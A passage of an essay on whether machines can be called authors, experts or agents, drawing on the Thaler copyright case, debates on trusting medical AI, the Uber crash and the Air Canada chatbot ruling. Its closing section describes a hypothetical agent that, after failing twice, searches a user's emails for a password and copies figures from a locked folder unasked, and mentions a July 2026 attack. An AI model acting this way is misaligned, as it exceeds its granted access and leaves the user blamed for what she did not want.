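A person who names a machine as the author of a work can be refused copyright in it. In 2018, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register the copyright in a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. He named his program, the Creativity Machine, as its author and himself as its owner. The US Copyright Office refused because no human had created the picture. A federal district court upheld the refusal in August 2023 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, an appeals court agreed in March 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026.

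The appeals court pointed out that copyright law assumes an author can own property, sign documents and have heirs, and that copyright normally lasts for the author's lifetime plus 70 years. A program has no lifetime in this sense and no heirs. Being an author in American law is therefore much like paying the rent, because both require a legal position that the machine lacks, whatever its intellect. The court didn't rely on a theory of creativity, so a literalist could accept the judgment and still hold that the Creativity Machine literally made the picture.

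Thaler also pointed out that the law sometimes treats companies as authors. If an employee writes a manual as part of her job, her company counts as its author. The court replied that under the statute the employer is only *considered* the author of something that a human being has made. This is rather like saying that Caesar built the bridge, since the attribution to the company depends on a person who literally did the work. Thaler had told the Copyright Office that in his case there was no such person.

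Thaler later argued that he was the author because he had built and used the machine. This is close to the metonymic reading, on which the machine "made" the picture because Thaler made it with the machine. The court refused to consider the argument because he hadn't presented it to the Copyright Office. By insisting that the program was the sole author, he had given up the kind of claim that photographers make. In 1884, the Supreme Court held that Napoleon Sarony was the author of his photograph of Oscar Wilde because he had posed Wilde and arranged the costume, background and light.

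Thaler might well have lost even if he had claimed authorship as the system's user. The Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that writing prompts doesn't generally give a person enough control to be the author of the output, though she may be the author of her changes to it or her arrangement of it. A picture produced from a short prompt may therefore have no author. This is a problem for the view that "The program drew it" always transfers the user's act to her tool, because legally, the user may not have done enough for the act to be hers.

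### Whether to trust a system like an expert

Medical software raises a different problem, because few patients can judge a diagnosis for themselves. According to the summary on PhilPeople, Boisseau's 2026 paper rejects the argument that, since patients can't see how either an AI system or a human expert works, they should trust both in the same way.

There is good reason to agree with Boisseau that this shared opacity doesn't justify equal trust. Dr Osei's patient can't follow her reasoning, but he trusts her because other dermatologists tested her before she qualified, her colleagues can question her conclusions, and she may lose her licence if she is careless. He can also expect her to tell him if she has never seen a mole like his, whereas her program may score any photograph, even one that is blurred or shows a coffee stain.

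Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the analogy was meant to show only that an AI system could be a source of authority and trust, not that it *is* an expert. They find Boisseau's objections unsuccessful, and argue that something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert. They are right that trust doesn't depend on taking cognitive predicates literally, since a nurse who relies on a thermometer doesn't think that it has diagnosed a fever. But if the program's score deserves trust because it has been right in many similar cases, comparing the program to Dr Osei adds little.

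It is also unclear what the record justifies. Duede argues that instruments and experts are relied on for different grounds, and that belief in the reliability of deep learning, the technique behind most current AI, can't be reduced to either. People trust a thermometer partly because they understand why mercury rises as it warms. Nobody can explain in a comparable way why the skin program gave a particular mole a low score, and the program can't lose its licence as a doctor can.

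Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, accepts that some AI systems are authorities because they are demonstrably more reliable than their users. He examines the view that their outputs should replace the user's own reasons instead of being added to them. If Dr Osei followed this view, she would rely on a low score alone, even if she had noticed that the mole had changed since the spring. Lange argues that the usual objections to deferring so completely to human experts apply even more strongly to AI systems, partly because these systems are opaque and don't show when they are failing.

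*Experts or Authorities?* (2024) goes further and denies that AI systems can have genuine expertise, because expertise requires understanding. It attributes the expertise instead to a person who has learned to work with a system. On this account, the patient should ask how well Dr Osei diagnoses moles *with* her program. The question is sensible even for a literalist, because a good doctor with a good program may still do badly if she overrules it in the wrong cases.

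People may also make the reverse comparison and think of experts as language models. Capraro (2026), in *LLMorphism*, fears that institutions will mistake expertise for the production of sophisticated text, since lectures, legal arguments and diagnoses all reach other people as words. Hospital managers who thought this way might conclude that anything that wrote equally good letters could replace Dr Osei. Capraro presents these effects as hypotheses and acknowledges that there is no direct evidence yet of how common the belief is or what effects it has.

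### When "only a tool" misleads

Refusing ever to call a machine an agent can also lead to mistakes. If Ann's employer investigates how the figures left the locked folder and writes that Ann copied them with a software tool, he will blame her for something she neither wanted nor knew about. He will also leave out that the software looked for another way in after failing twice, which is what he most needs to know before he lets anyone use it again. Describing the July 2026 attack as something OpenAI's staff did with a tool would omit the same sort of fact.

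The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having limited control over it. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been watching a show on her phone. Investigators found that the software detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the collision but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian. They also found that the car's built-in emergency braking didn't operate while Uber's system was driving. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, and Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She could have braked, so she bears some blame, but "Vasquez hit a pedestrian with her car" would describe the crash poorly.

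Companies can benefit from describing a machine as responsible for what it says. In a Canadian case decided in 2024, Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline denied liability. The tribunal took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected this and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website. Nobody had to decide whether the chatbot literally told the passenger anything, because the airline had put it there to answer customers.

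Design can encourage either mistake. So and colleagues want interfaces that make the differences between language models and people more visible, such as an artificial parrot that sits on the user's shoulder. The parrot is a reasonable reminder that fluent speech needn't express any intention, but it would be a bad reminder of what Ann's agent can do, such as search her emails.

Freire and colleagues suggest the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some independence, while people still set those goals and the conditions of its use. The term doesn't attribute human-like intentions or moral responsibility to the system. With this term, Ann's employer could record that the agent found the password by itself, that Ann had asked only for a report, and that whoever set up the agent had given it access to her emails. Boisseau and a literalist could both accept that record, and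 the employer could use it to decide who should have prevented the copying.
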